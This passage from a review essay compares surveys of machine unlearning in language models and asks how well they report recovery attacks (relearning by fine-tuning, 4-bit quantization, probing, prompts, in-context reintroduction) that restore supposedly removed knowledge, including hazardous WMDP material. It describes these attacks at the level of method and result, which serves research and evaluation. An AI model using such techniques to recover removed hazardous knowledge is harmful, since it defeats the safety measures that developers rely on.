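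Gradient ascent is also an odd choice of method. Shankar and colleagues cite a result from Pang and colleagues as a sign of its severe instability. On a Harry Potter benchmark, it raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B, an open model, to around $10^{71}$. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model that picked at random from 50,000 tokens would score 50,000. Developers usually address the instability by adding a retain term, but storing the model in 4 bits can reverse the forgetting. Customers could then extract the text by chatting with the compressed model. The survey says that suppression is enough when customers have only chat access, which is where its missing discussion of quantization matters most.

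A table rates the "adversarial robustness" of 13 gradient-based methods relative to one another. NPO gets Moderate and plain gradient ascent gets Low, which is the opposite of the rating Geng and colleagues gave gradient ascent for robust forgetting. Like the earlier survey, this one states no test for its ratings. Forgetting-MarI, which tries to remove only what the forget set adds to the retain set, gets the highest rating, Moderate to High. The survey's main evidence for this method is a guarantee against membership inference, which doesn't show that the method would withstand relearning. The table omits RMU, the method with the clearest recovery result in the survey.

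Shankar and colleagues also report that Fan and colleagues' defence, applied to NPO, was as robust as TAR and ran more than 600 times faster. The speed is useful, but matching TAR's robustness is a modest standard, because TAR's developers had found that fine-tuning with little compute could defeat it.

### A rule for claims

Xu and colleagues approach the problem from the tester's side. Their survey covers language models on their own as well as systems that add document search, memory or tools, where a deleted fact may survive outside the model. They want any claim of removal to state its routes $p$ (the ways in which the information could come out), its conditions $a$ (what access or attack the tester tried) and its times $h$ (how long after unlearning). An unlearned system passes only if

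$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p, \qquad Q_h \ge \eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_h \le \kappa$$

for every route, condition and time on the list. $V$ is how much of the target's influence remains, $Q$ is how useful the system still is, and $D$ is how much the procedure has changed material that should have stayed the same. The tester fixes the three limits before judging the result.

Chen and colleagues' TOFU results illustrate this rule. Suppose the limit for extraction strength is 0.15. Their RMU model scored 0.054 before any attack, 0.123 after relearning on retain data and 0.139 after relearning on forget data, so it passes under all three conditions. After relearning on both kinds of data, it scored 0.755 and fails. The evidence therefore supports the claim that RMU kept extraction strength below 0.15 when the model was fine-tuned on either kind of data alone, but not the claim that RMU removed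 the model's knowledge of the fictional authors.

A missing test leaves a claim unsupported, and a tester can't turn a failure into a pass by dropping the failed component from the system under review. These rules are stricter than ordinary practice, in which a paper reports the attacks it happened to run. But Xu and colleagues set no minimum list of attacks. A developer who lists direct questions as the only test condition can pass, as long as the claim covers only direct questions. Such a claim is honest but not necessarily useful, and readers still have to notice which attacks are absent.

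They propose two ratios to make gaps visible. With $w_p$ as the weight given to a route, $z_p = 1$ if the tester completed the tests on it and $b_p = 1$ if it passed them all,

$$\text{Tested} = \frac{\sum_p w_p z_p}{\sum_p w_p}, \qquad \text{Passed} = \frac{\sum_p w_p z_p b_p}{\sum_p w_p}.$$

An address might survive in a model, in a summary of a user's profile and in a cache of earlier replies. If a tester checks the first two and only the model passes, 2/3 of the routes have been checked and 1/3 have passed. Counting ten kinds of prompt to the model as separate routes, each of which passes, would raise these ratios to 11/12 and 10/12 with no change to the system. Xu and colleagues recognise this problem and ask that studies use the same list of routes before anyone compares their ratios.

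### Six kinds of evidence

The survey groups the evidence for a claim under six headings. Efficacy is how much the target's influence has fallen. Specificity is whether other information, especially closely related facts, has survived, and utility is whether the model keeps its general abilities. Robustness covers attempts to recover the knowledge. Persistence is whether the target stays gone after later updates, and completeness is whether the tester has checked every place where it might remain.

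One table applies these headings to published work. Its entries for standalone models include OpenUnlearning, a framework for comparing methods and metrics under matched conditions. A tick below means that Xu and colleagues identified at least a partial test, and a dash means that they identified none.

| Work | Efficacy | Specificity | Utility | Robustness | Persistence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
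| TOFU | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| WMDP with RMU | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| MUSE | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| OpenUnlearning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Leak@k | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |

In the row for WMDP with RMU, the evidence of efficacy is accuracy on hazardous questions, and the evidence of utility is MMLU. The researchers also fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forget texts and tested it again on the cybersecurity questions. The survey counts this direct attempt at recovery as a full test of robustness. It gives the same experiment only partial credit for persistence, because the experiment retests an earlier target after the model has changed but covers a single round of fine-tuning rather than months of updates. Xu and colleagues put a dash under completeness because they found no inventory of the places where the knowledge might survive.

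The marks record whether a paper provides evidence on a question, whatever the result. An experiment that brings all the knowledge back gets the same mark for robustness as one that brings back none. *Leak@k* is the clearest case, since it has the mark for showing that repeated sampling exposes answers. Xu and colleagues explain this in the text and warn that the table doesn't rank performance, but someone who looks only at the table could take a mark under "Robustness" to mean that RMU is robust. A column for the outcome would have prevented this confusion.

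The table is most useful for showing what each benchmark does not test. Many papers rely on TOFU, but the dashes in its row mean that a good score on the original benchmark is not evidence about recovery. The blank for MUSE under persistence is less obvious, because MUSE does test successive removal requests. Xu and colleagues point out that it measures how useful the model remains over those requests, not whether the first deletion still holds after the last.

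Shankar et al. list WMDP as having no adversarial evaluation, whereas Xu et al. credit it with a robustness test. They probably differ because Shankar et al. judge the benchmark itself, which is a set of multiple-choice questions, while Xu et al. judge the paper that introduced it together with RMU. That paper includes a relearning test, which developers don't get if they download only the questions.

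### Controls for recovery tests

Xu and colleagues give false positives more attention than most earlier surveys do. Citing Chen and colleagues' soft-token experiments, they call for negative controls, which means running the same attack on strings the model never learned. They also ask for controls that separate the effect of a relearning text's topic from the effect of its sentence structure.

For relearning and quantization, they require an "equally transformed reference", meaning that the tester must fine-tune or compress the comparison model in the same way as the unlearned model. Zhang and colleagues' compressed reference models scored well above zero even though they had never seen the texts, so only the amount by which the unlearned model outscores the reference is evidence of retained knowledge. A developer who claims that a compressed model is still useful must also measure its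 usefulness after compression.

In their scheme, each of the other attacks starts from a fresh copy of the unlearned model so that one doesn't affect the next. This keeps results easy to interpret, but it could miss combinations such as the one that defeated RMU on TOFU. A tester following the scheme would have to list such a combination as a separate condition.

Their reporting requirements cover the other information a reader needs to judge a recovery result: the attacker's access, the number of samples, the reference model, and evidence that the original model knew the target. They also address in-context reintroduction, so the survey covers all five routes of recovery. They treat this route as a matter of policy. The removal request should specify whether users may supply the information again, and tests should distinguish a model's permitted use of the prompt from recall from its weights.

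### Successes with figures and recoveries without

The survey is much less specific about what recovery tests have found. It cites experiments on prompts, relearning, quantization, reasoning and repeated sampling, and concludes that recovery tests "can overturn apparent success", but it gives no figure for how much knowledge returns to a standalone model. A reader learns that 4-bit storage matters, but not whether it restores 2% of the knowledge or most of it.

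The survey does give figures for successful results. ReGLU, which confines unlearning to a small set of added weights, lowered average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for a rival method, and kept at least 95% of the original MMLU score. ToolDelete, which makes a model forget how to use chosen software tools, cut performance on those tools from 75.7 to 28.7 and left performance on the others almost unchanged. The survey reports no relearning or compression results for either method.

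The survey reports more about systems with a memory. In one experiment, researchers planted invented secrets in the conversation histories of an assistant that stored both the raw text and a summary of key facts. After they deleted only the raw text, attacks still extracted secrets word for word, with a leakage score of 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another. Rewriting the summaries halved the scores, and deleting everything brought them to zero. A medical system called SBU had the reverse problem. It no longer retrieved any deleted memories, but the model still correctly answered 73.0% of the questions about what it was meant to forget. These figures show that deleting a record and removing knowledge from the weights need separate tests.

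The advice on choosing a method takes little account of recovery. A table of representative methods lists balancing the retain loss as the main limitation of NPO and the coverage of the retain set as that of RMU. Neither entry mentions relearning. For Yuan and colleagues' defence, the table lists training overhead but omits the loss of knowledge on neighbouring topics. The accompanying text doesn't claim too much, because it attributes each success to a particular model and benchmark, but the warning about recovery is in another section.

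The abstract and conclusion have a similar weakness. The abstract says that recovery tests "affect reported outcomes", and the conclusion says that they can change comparisons between methods. Both statements are accurate, but a newcomer would not learn from either that supposedly removed knowledge has repeatedly been recovered.

### The group's own relearning results

Xu and colleagues could have used their own recovery results. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* shares six of its eight authors with their September survey, including Xiaoyu Xu, the first author of both. Besides tests with 100 unlearning requests, the paper reports a test in which Yi-6B was given a single request, using gradient ascent and a term that keeps the model's answers close to the original's. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 66.2% at the highest learning rate, and one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back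 to about 77%. The survey lists the paper among its references, but its prose doesn't discuss these results. It does discuss other work by the group, including two of the 15 benchmarks in its overview.

An earlier survey by eight of the same people, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning* (Xu, Du and colleagues, March 2026), cited the paper for the warning that fine-tuning methods without careful controls may produce "superficial forgetting", in which the knowledge isn't truly removed. The warning appeared in the discussion of methods, where a reader choosing one would see it. The September survey explains far better how to test for recovery, but its passages on NPO and RMU omit the warning.

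### How the surveys found their evidence

Xu and colleagues name the databases and types of search term they used, but acknowledge that complete queries, dated search results and counts of screened papers are unavailable, so nobody can reconstruct the search or tell how many recovery papers they considered and left out. They don't claim to have covered everything, and their reference list omits Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments and Feng and colleagues' work on false positives. They don't claim that independent reviewers agreed on which papers to include, and they describe the coding of the evidence table as qualitative.

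Shankar and colleagues print their search queries, which makes some omissions easier to check. They searched for preprints with both "LLM" and "unlearn" in the title. The survey doesn't describe Zhang and colleagues' quantization experiment or Hu and colleagues' relearning experiment, although both papers' titles contain both terms and both papers date from 2024, well within the search period.

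## Where the surveys agree and differ

At least seven of the twelve surveys warn that methods that act only on the prompt leave the knowledge in the model. The surveys agree much less about methods that change the weights. For example, Geng and colleagues rate gradient ascent High for robust forgetting, while Shankar and colleagues rate its adversarial robustness Low.

The table below compares how the surveys report the five recovery routes. "Named" means a survey mentions a route or says it can restore knowledge, and "explained" means it also describes how the attack works or what it reveals. "Figures" means the survey gives a score measured after the attack on a model that had undergone unlearning. A dash means the survey doesn't connect the route with recovery. If a survey has several versions, the table counts what appears in any of them.

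The last column shows whether recovery affects how a survey describes, rates or advises on particular methods. A survey would get a "Yes" only if it put a warning beside each common method that researchers had already reversed, and no survey gets one. A question mark means that the evidence for a cell is thin or that a neighbouring mark would be just as defensible.

| Survey | Relearning | Prompts | Probing | Quantization | Context | In abstract or conclusion | Affects methods |
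|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2023 | – | – | – | – | – | No | – |
| Qu and colleagues, March 2024 | – | Explained | – | – | – | Abstract? | No |
| Yi Xu, April 2024 | Named? | – | – | – | – | Conclusion? | No |
| *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, April 2024 | –? | Explained | Explained | – | – | No? | Partly |
| Zheyuan Liu and colleagues, July 2024 | Named? | Explained | – | – | – | No? | No |
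| Sijia Liu and colleagues, revised 2024 | Explained | Explained | Named? | – | Named? | Conclusion | No? |
| Geng and colleagues, May 2025 | Explained | Explained | Explained? | Figures | Explained? | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues, June 2025 | Explained | Figures | Explained? | Named | – | Abstract | Partly |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | Explained | Explained? | Named? | Named | Explained | No | Partly |
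| Lizzo and Heck, 2026 | Explained | Named | Named? | – | – | Abstract | No |
| Shankar and colleagues, July 2026 | Explained | Explained | Figures? | – | – | Both | Partly |
| Xu and colleagues, September 2026 | Explained | Explained | Named | Explained | Explained | Both | Partly |

Probing has more doubtful cells than any other column. Some researchers recover knowledge by removing a direction from a model's activations or by restoring part of the original model's computation. These attacks change the model's behaviour instead of detecting the knowledge stored in it, so they don't fit any of the five routes exactly. The table counts them as probing.

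Some surveys are also hard to classify on relearning. Yi Xu defines relearning time as a metric but gives no results for language models, and Zheyuan Liu and colleagues discuss later fine-tuning mainly as a source of new unwanted knowledge. Shankar and colleagues cite *Digital Forgetting* for the finding that relearning works, but its chapter on challenges doesn't discuss the attack.

The table omits a 2025 survey by Le-Khac and Truong. Shankar and colleagues credit it with making robustness one of four objectives of unlearning and with being among the first to assess threat models.

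### Coverage by route and year

Prompt attacks appear in ten surveys and relearning in nine. Probing appears in eight, but six of those cells are doubtful. Quantization and in-context reintroduction appear in only four surveys each.

The count for quantization is low partly because only the last six surveys could have reported Zhang and colleagues' result of October 2024, and four of them did. Timing explains less of the low count for in-context reintroduction, because Lynch and colleagues tested it in February 2024 and Shumailov and colleagues published their argument about it later that year.

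These two routes need the least skill. The surveys devote more space to routes that usually involve a deliberate attack, so a company that expects no attackers could read several surveys and still miss the way it is itself most likely to restore the removed knowledge.

Only three of the 60 route cells contain figures, and each figure lacks a comparison needed to interpret it, such as the score just before the attack or the score of a model that never saw the texts.

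No survey clearly gives scores before and after relearning, although researchers have tested that route more thoroughly than any other.

Coverage improved over time. The six surveys from 2023 and 2024 mention a recovery route in 10 of 24 cells, and the six later surveys do so in 21 of 24. These counts exclude quantization, which the earlier surveys couldn't have known about. If every doubtful mention is counted as an absence, the numbers fall to 6 and 14, so the trend doesn't depend on generous coding. Recovery also became more prominent. It clearly appears in the abstract or conclusion of one of the first six surveys and four of the last six.

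The improvement wasn't steady, however. The 2026 surveys by Lizzo and Heck and by Shankar and colleagues cover fewer routes than the 2025 survey by Geng and colleagues.

A survey that covers more recovery routes doesn't necessarily give better advice. Geng and colleagues mention all five routes but recommend gradient ascent for robust forgetting. Shankar and colleagues mention only three, and conclude that no method they reviewed is adequate for hazardous knowledge.

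### Recovery without consequences for the methods

Eleven surveys acknowledge in some form that removed knowledge can be recovered. In six of them, this has no clear effect on what the authors say about particular methods, though the survey by Sijia Liu and colleagues is debatable because it describes methods without rating them. In the other five, it partly affects what the authors say. For example, Qiu and colleagues warn that anyone can switch off an added module, but give no such warning for NPO.

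*Digital Forgetting* is the early exception. It explains two of Patil and colleagues' attacks on a model's inner layers. One collects the most likely words at every layer, and the other collects the words whose probability changes most from one layer to the next. The survey then applies this evidence to families of methods, warning that models trained on human feedback may retain information they refuse to output, and that facts "deleted" by editing can still be extracted from hidden states. It also notes that editing a model's answer to one question may not change its answers to rephrased versions.

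*Digital Forgetting* appeared in April 2024, before most of the recovery experiments, so a survey could still report recovery by the attacks then known alongside the methods they affected. But Shankar and colleagues describe it as not examining robustness, and readers who rely on their summary would miss one of the better early accounts of recovery.

In a survey from the same month, Yi Xu defines unlearning strictly but doesn't apply the definition when summing up the methods that change weights. The definition requires the unlearned model's weights and performance to be as close as possible to those of a retrained model. Xu writes that the methods "show promise in achieving efficient and effective unlearning", without comparing any of them with a retrained model.

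### Possible explanations

Publication dates explain many of the early gaps. Si and colleagues wrote before anyone had published a relearning or quantization test of an unlearned language model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed important work because the field moves so fast. But dates don't explain why Shankar and colleagues omit a quantization result that was 21 months old, or why Geng and colleagues' ratings conflict with a paper they cite.

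How surveys are organised may also matter. Ren and colleagues observe that existing surveys often arrange methods by technique. Such surveys describe each method in its own entry and cover attacks in a later chapter on evaluation or open problems, as Geng and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Lizzo and Heck do.

Organising a survey by technique makes it easy to separate methods from their failures, but doesn't make it necessary. Shankar and colleagues also group methods by technique, but ask whether each group suppresses knowledge, weakens it or removes it. *Digital Forgetting* groups methods by the part of the system they change, then returns to several of the groups to discuss what those methods leave behind. Both surveys are evidence against the inference that the layout causes authors to leave warnings out of the entries.

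A third possibility is that surveys base their account of each method's success on the paper that introduced it. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods and recorded which tests the original papers had run. The table below counts the methods by the type of recovery test in those papers. A method can appear in both attack columns.

| Type of method | Methods | Attacks on the weights | Attacks through prompts | Neither |
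|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to resist recovery | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Other methods | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The four methods with neither kind of test include NPO and gradient difference. The count of attacks on the weights may be slightly too low, because Xu and colleagues say the paper on WMDP and RMU includes a relearning test that Fan and colleagues don't list. Even so, the original papers report relearning scores mainly for methods designed to withstand relearning. For the other methods, they may report only scores on ordinary questions.

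The scores can also mislead. Fan and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests often overstate success because they don't measure the model's free-form answers. Thaker and colleagues argued in 2024 that benchmarks are a weak measure of progress, and built a simple filter that passed the TOFU benchmark without removing any knowledge.

The 2026 paper *Position*, on overuse of the word "unlearning", describes how this weakness affects reports of success. TOFU compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but some later papers use its questions without that comparison and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. MUSE also includes a retrained model, but two of its criteria treat lower word overlap with the original text as better. On those criteria, a model that refuses every question scores better than the retrained model it is supposed to imitate.

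The missing tests and weak scores are well documented. They probably led surveys to leave out recovery, but this is an inference. Geng and colleagues list the lack of original experiments as a limitation of their survey and say it prevents them from validating the ideas they discuss.

Original papers sometimes report their own failures. *Digital Forgetting* cites an example from Eldan and Russinovich's paper, in which the unlearned model included Hogwarts when asked to list fictional schools. Si and colleagues leave this example out of their account of the same paper. Qu and colleagues ran their own tests on the Harry Potter model, but the results did not lead them to change their verdict.

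Methods are difficult to compare because attack settings differ so much. *Digital Forgetting* calls a fair comparison impossible because data, models and metrics vary so widely. Xu and colleagues avoid ranking methods for similar reasons. Fan and colleagues found that the ranking can depend on the attack. RMU and its relatives resist relearning on forget data less well than NPO but resist fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better.

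The problem remains even when the settings match. Xu and colleagues cite results from OpenUnlearning, which tested methods on TOFU under the same conditions. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, ranked above RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and usefulness, although RMU suppressed memorised text more strongly. Gradient difference also suppressed the text strongly, but scored worse on privacy because its behaviour moved away from the retrained model's. When the researchers left privacy out of the score, gradient difference ranked higher.

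Incompatible experimental settings are a good reason not to rank methods, but they don't explain why a survey would leave out a result altogether, since it can report an individual score along with the model, the attack and the access required. They also make it harder to justify the ratings by Geng and colleagues and by Shankar and colleagues, because neither group gives a test that would put different experiments on the same scale.

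### The case that the surveys are candid enough

One possible defense of the surveys is that most relearning and probing attacks require the weights, which many companies never release. If users can only send prompts, it may be enough that the model doesn't answer. *Position* accepts this where the aim is only to control what a system discloses. *Digital Forgetting* similarly considers any method that fixes the output sufficient for toxic or copyrighted text, but recommends removing personal data from the weights.

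This is a sound defence of a limited claim about a private model, but not of a general claim that a method "erases" knowledge, which leaves out the condition that makes it acceptable. Shankar and colleagues point out that most published evaluations assume attackers can only send prompts, which understates the threat in most real deployments. For example, the architecture of every major open model is public, so attackers can easily learn more about their target than these tests assume.

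The research also relies on open models. *Digital Forgetting* lists the models used in the work it reviews, from small ones such as BERT to Llama 2, and anyone can download them. If a developer applies unlearning to such a model and releases the result, users can fine-tune it. Even a company that keeps its weights private may compress the model or train it further, so it needs to know about recovery too.

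The second defence is that fine-tuning on the forget set may teach the model the answers again, so a survey that counted every such recovery as a failure would be unfair to the unlearning method. When classifying published tests, Xu and colleagues treat renewed exposure to forget data as an attack condition, but not automatically as a breach of the removal policy.

The objection applies to some experiments but not to the best-controlled ones, such as Łucki and colleagues' pruning and Deeb and Roger's retraining on independent facts. This kind of caution also cannot explain most of the gaps in the table. Only Ren and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues clearly warn that an attack can supply the answer it appears to recover, and a survey that left out weak relearning results for this reason would be expected to state it.

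The surveys may simply be following the field's usage. If "unlearning" covers any method that stops a model from answering, calling NPO successful doesn't imply that the knowledge is gone. *Position* would reserve the word for removing the influence of training data. It classes gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and Eldan and Russinovich's method as editing.

The paper's criticism of how results are reported applies whichever terms a survey uses. It is aimed at researchers who describe their goal as deletion and then report success when scores on forget questions fall towards zero. In one example, a developer has trained a model without permission on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model. If the developer makes its model refuse the original problems, the model will pass a test based on them, even though it may keep the general skill it gained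 from the solutions.

Stricter terms would make claims of success easier to interpret, but they wouldn't show how easily removed knowledge can be recovered or how much of it returns. A reader who learns that NPO is "suppression" still doesn't know whether it would take ten texts or ten thousand to undo it. *Position* itself cites recovery through fine-tuning and quantization without reporting how much knowledge returned.

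The last defence is that a survey is a catalogue, meant to tell readers which methods exist and how they work. The changing order of methods in OpenUnlearning's results also suggests that ranking them could do more harm than good. This defence justifies Qiu and colleagues' decision not to rate methods for robustness, but it doesn't apply to Zheyuan Liu and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, or Shankar and colleagues, who do rate them. It also doesn't apply to a survey that uses its entries to praise a method, because such a survey could record reported failures as well as reported successes.

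A survey could report recovery evidence for each method in little space. For RMU, it could list the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, and note that the relearning attack requires access to the weights. For methods that nobody has attacked, the survey could write "not tested". This would show readers how much evidence supports each claim of forgetting without ranking the methods.
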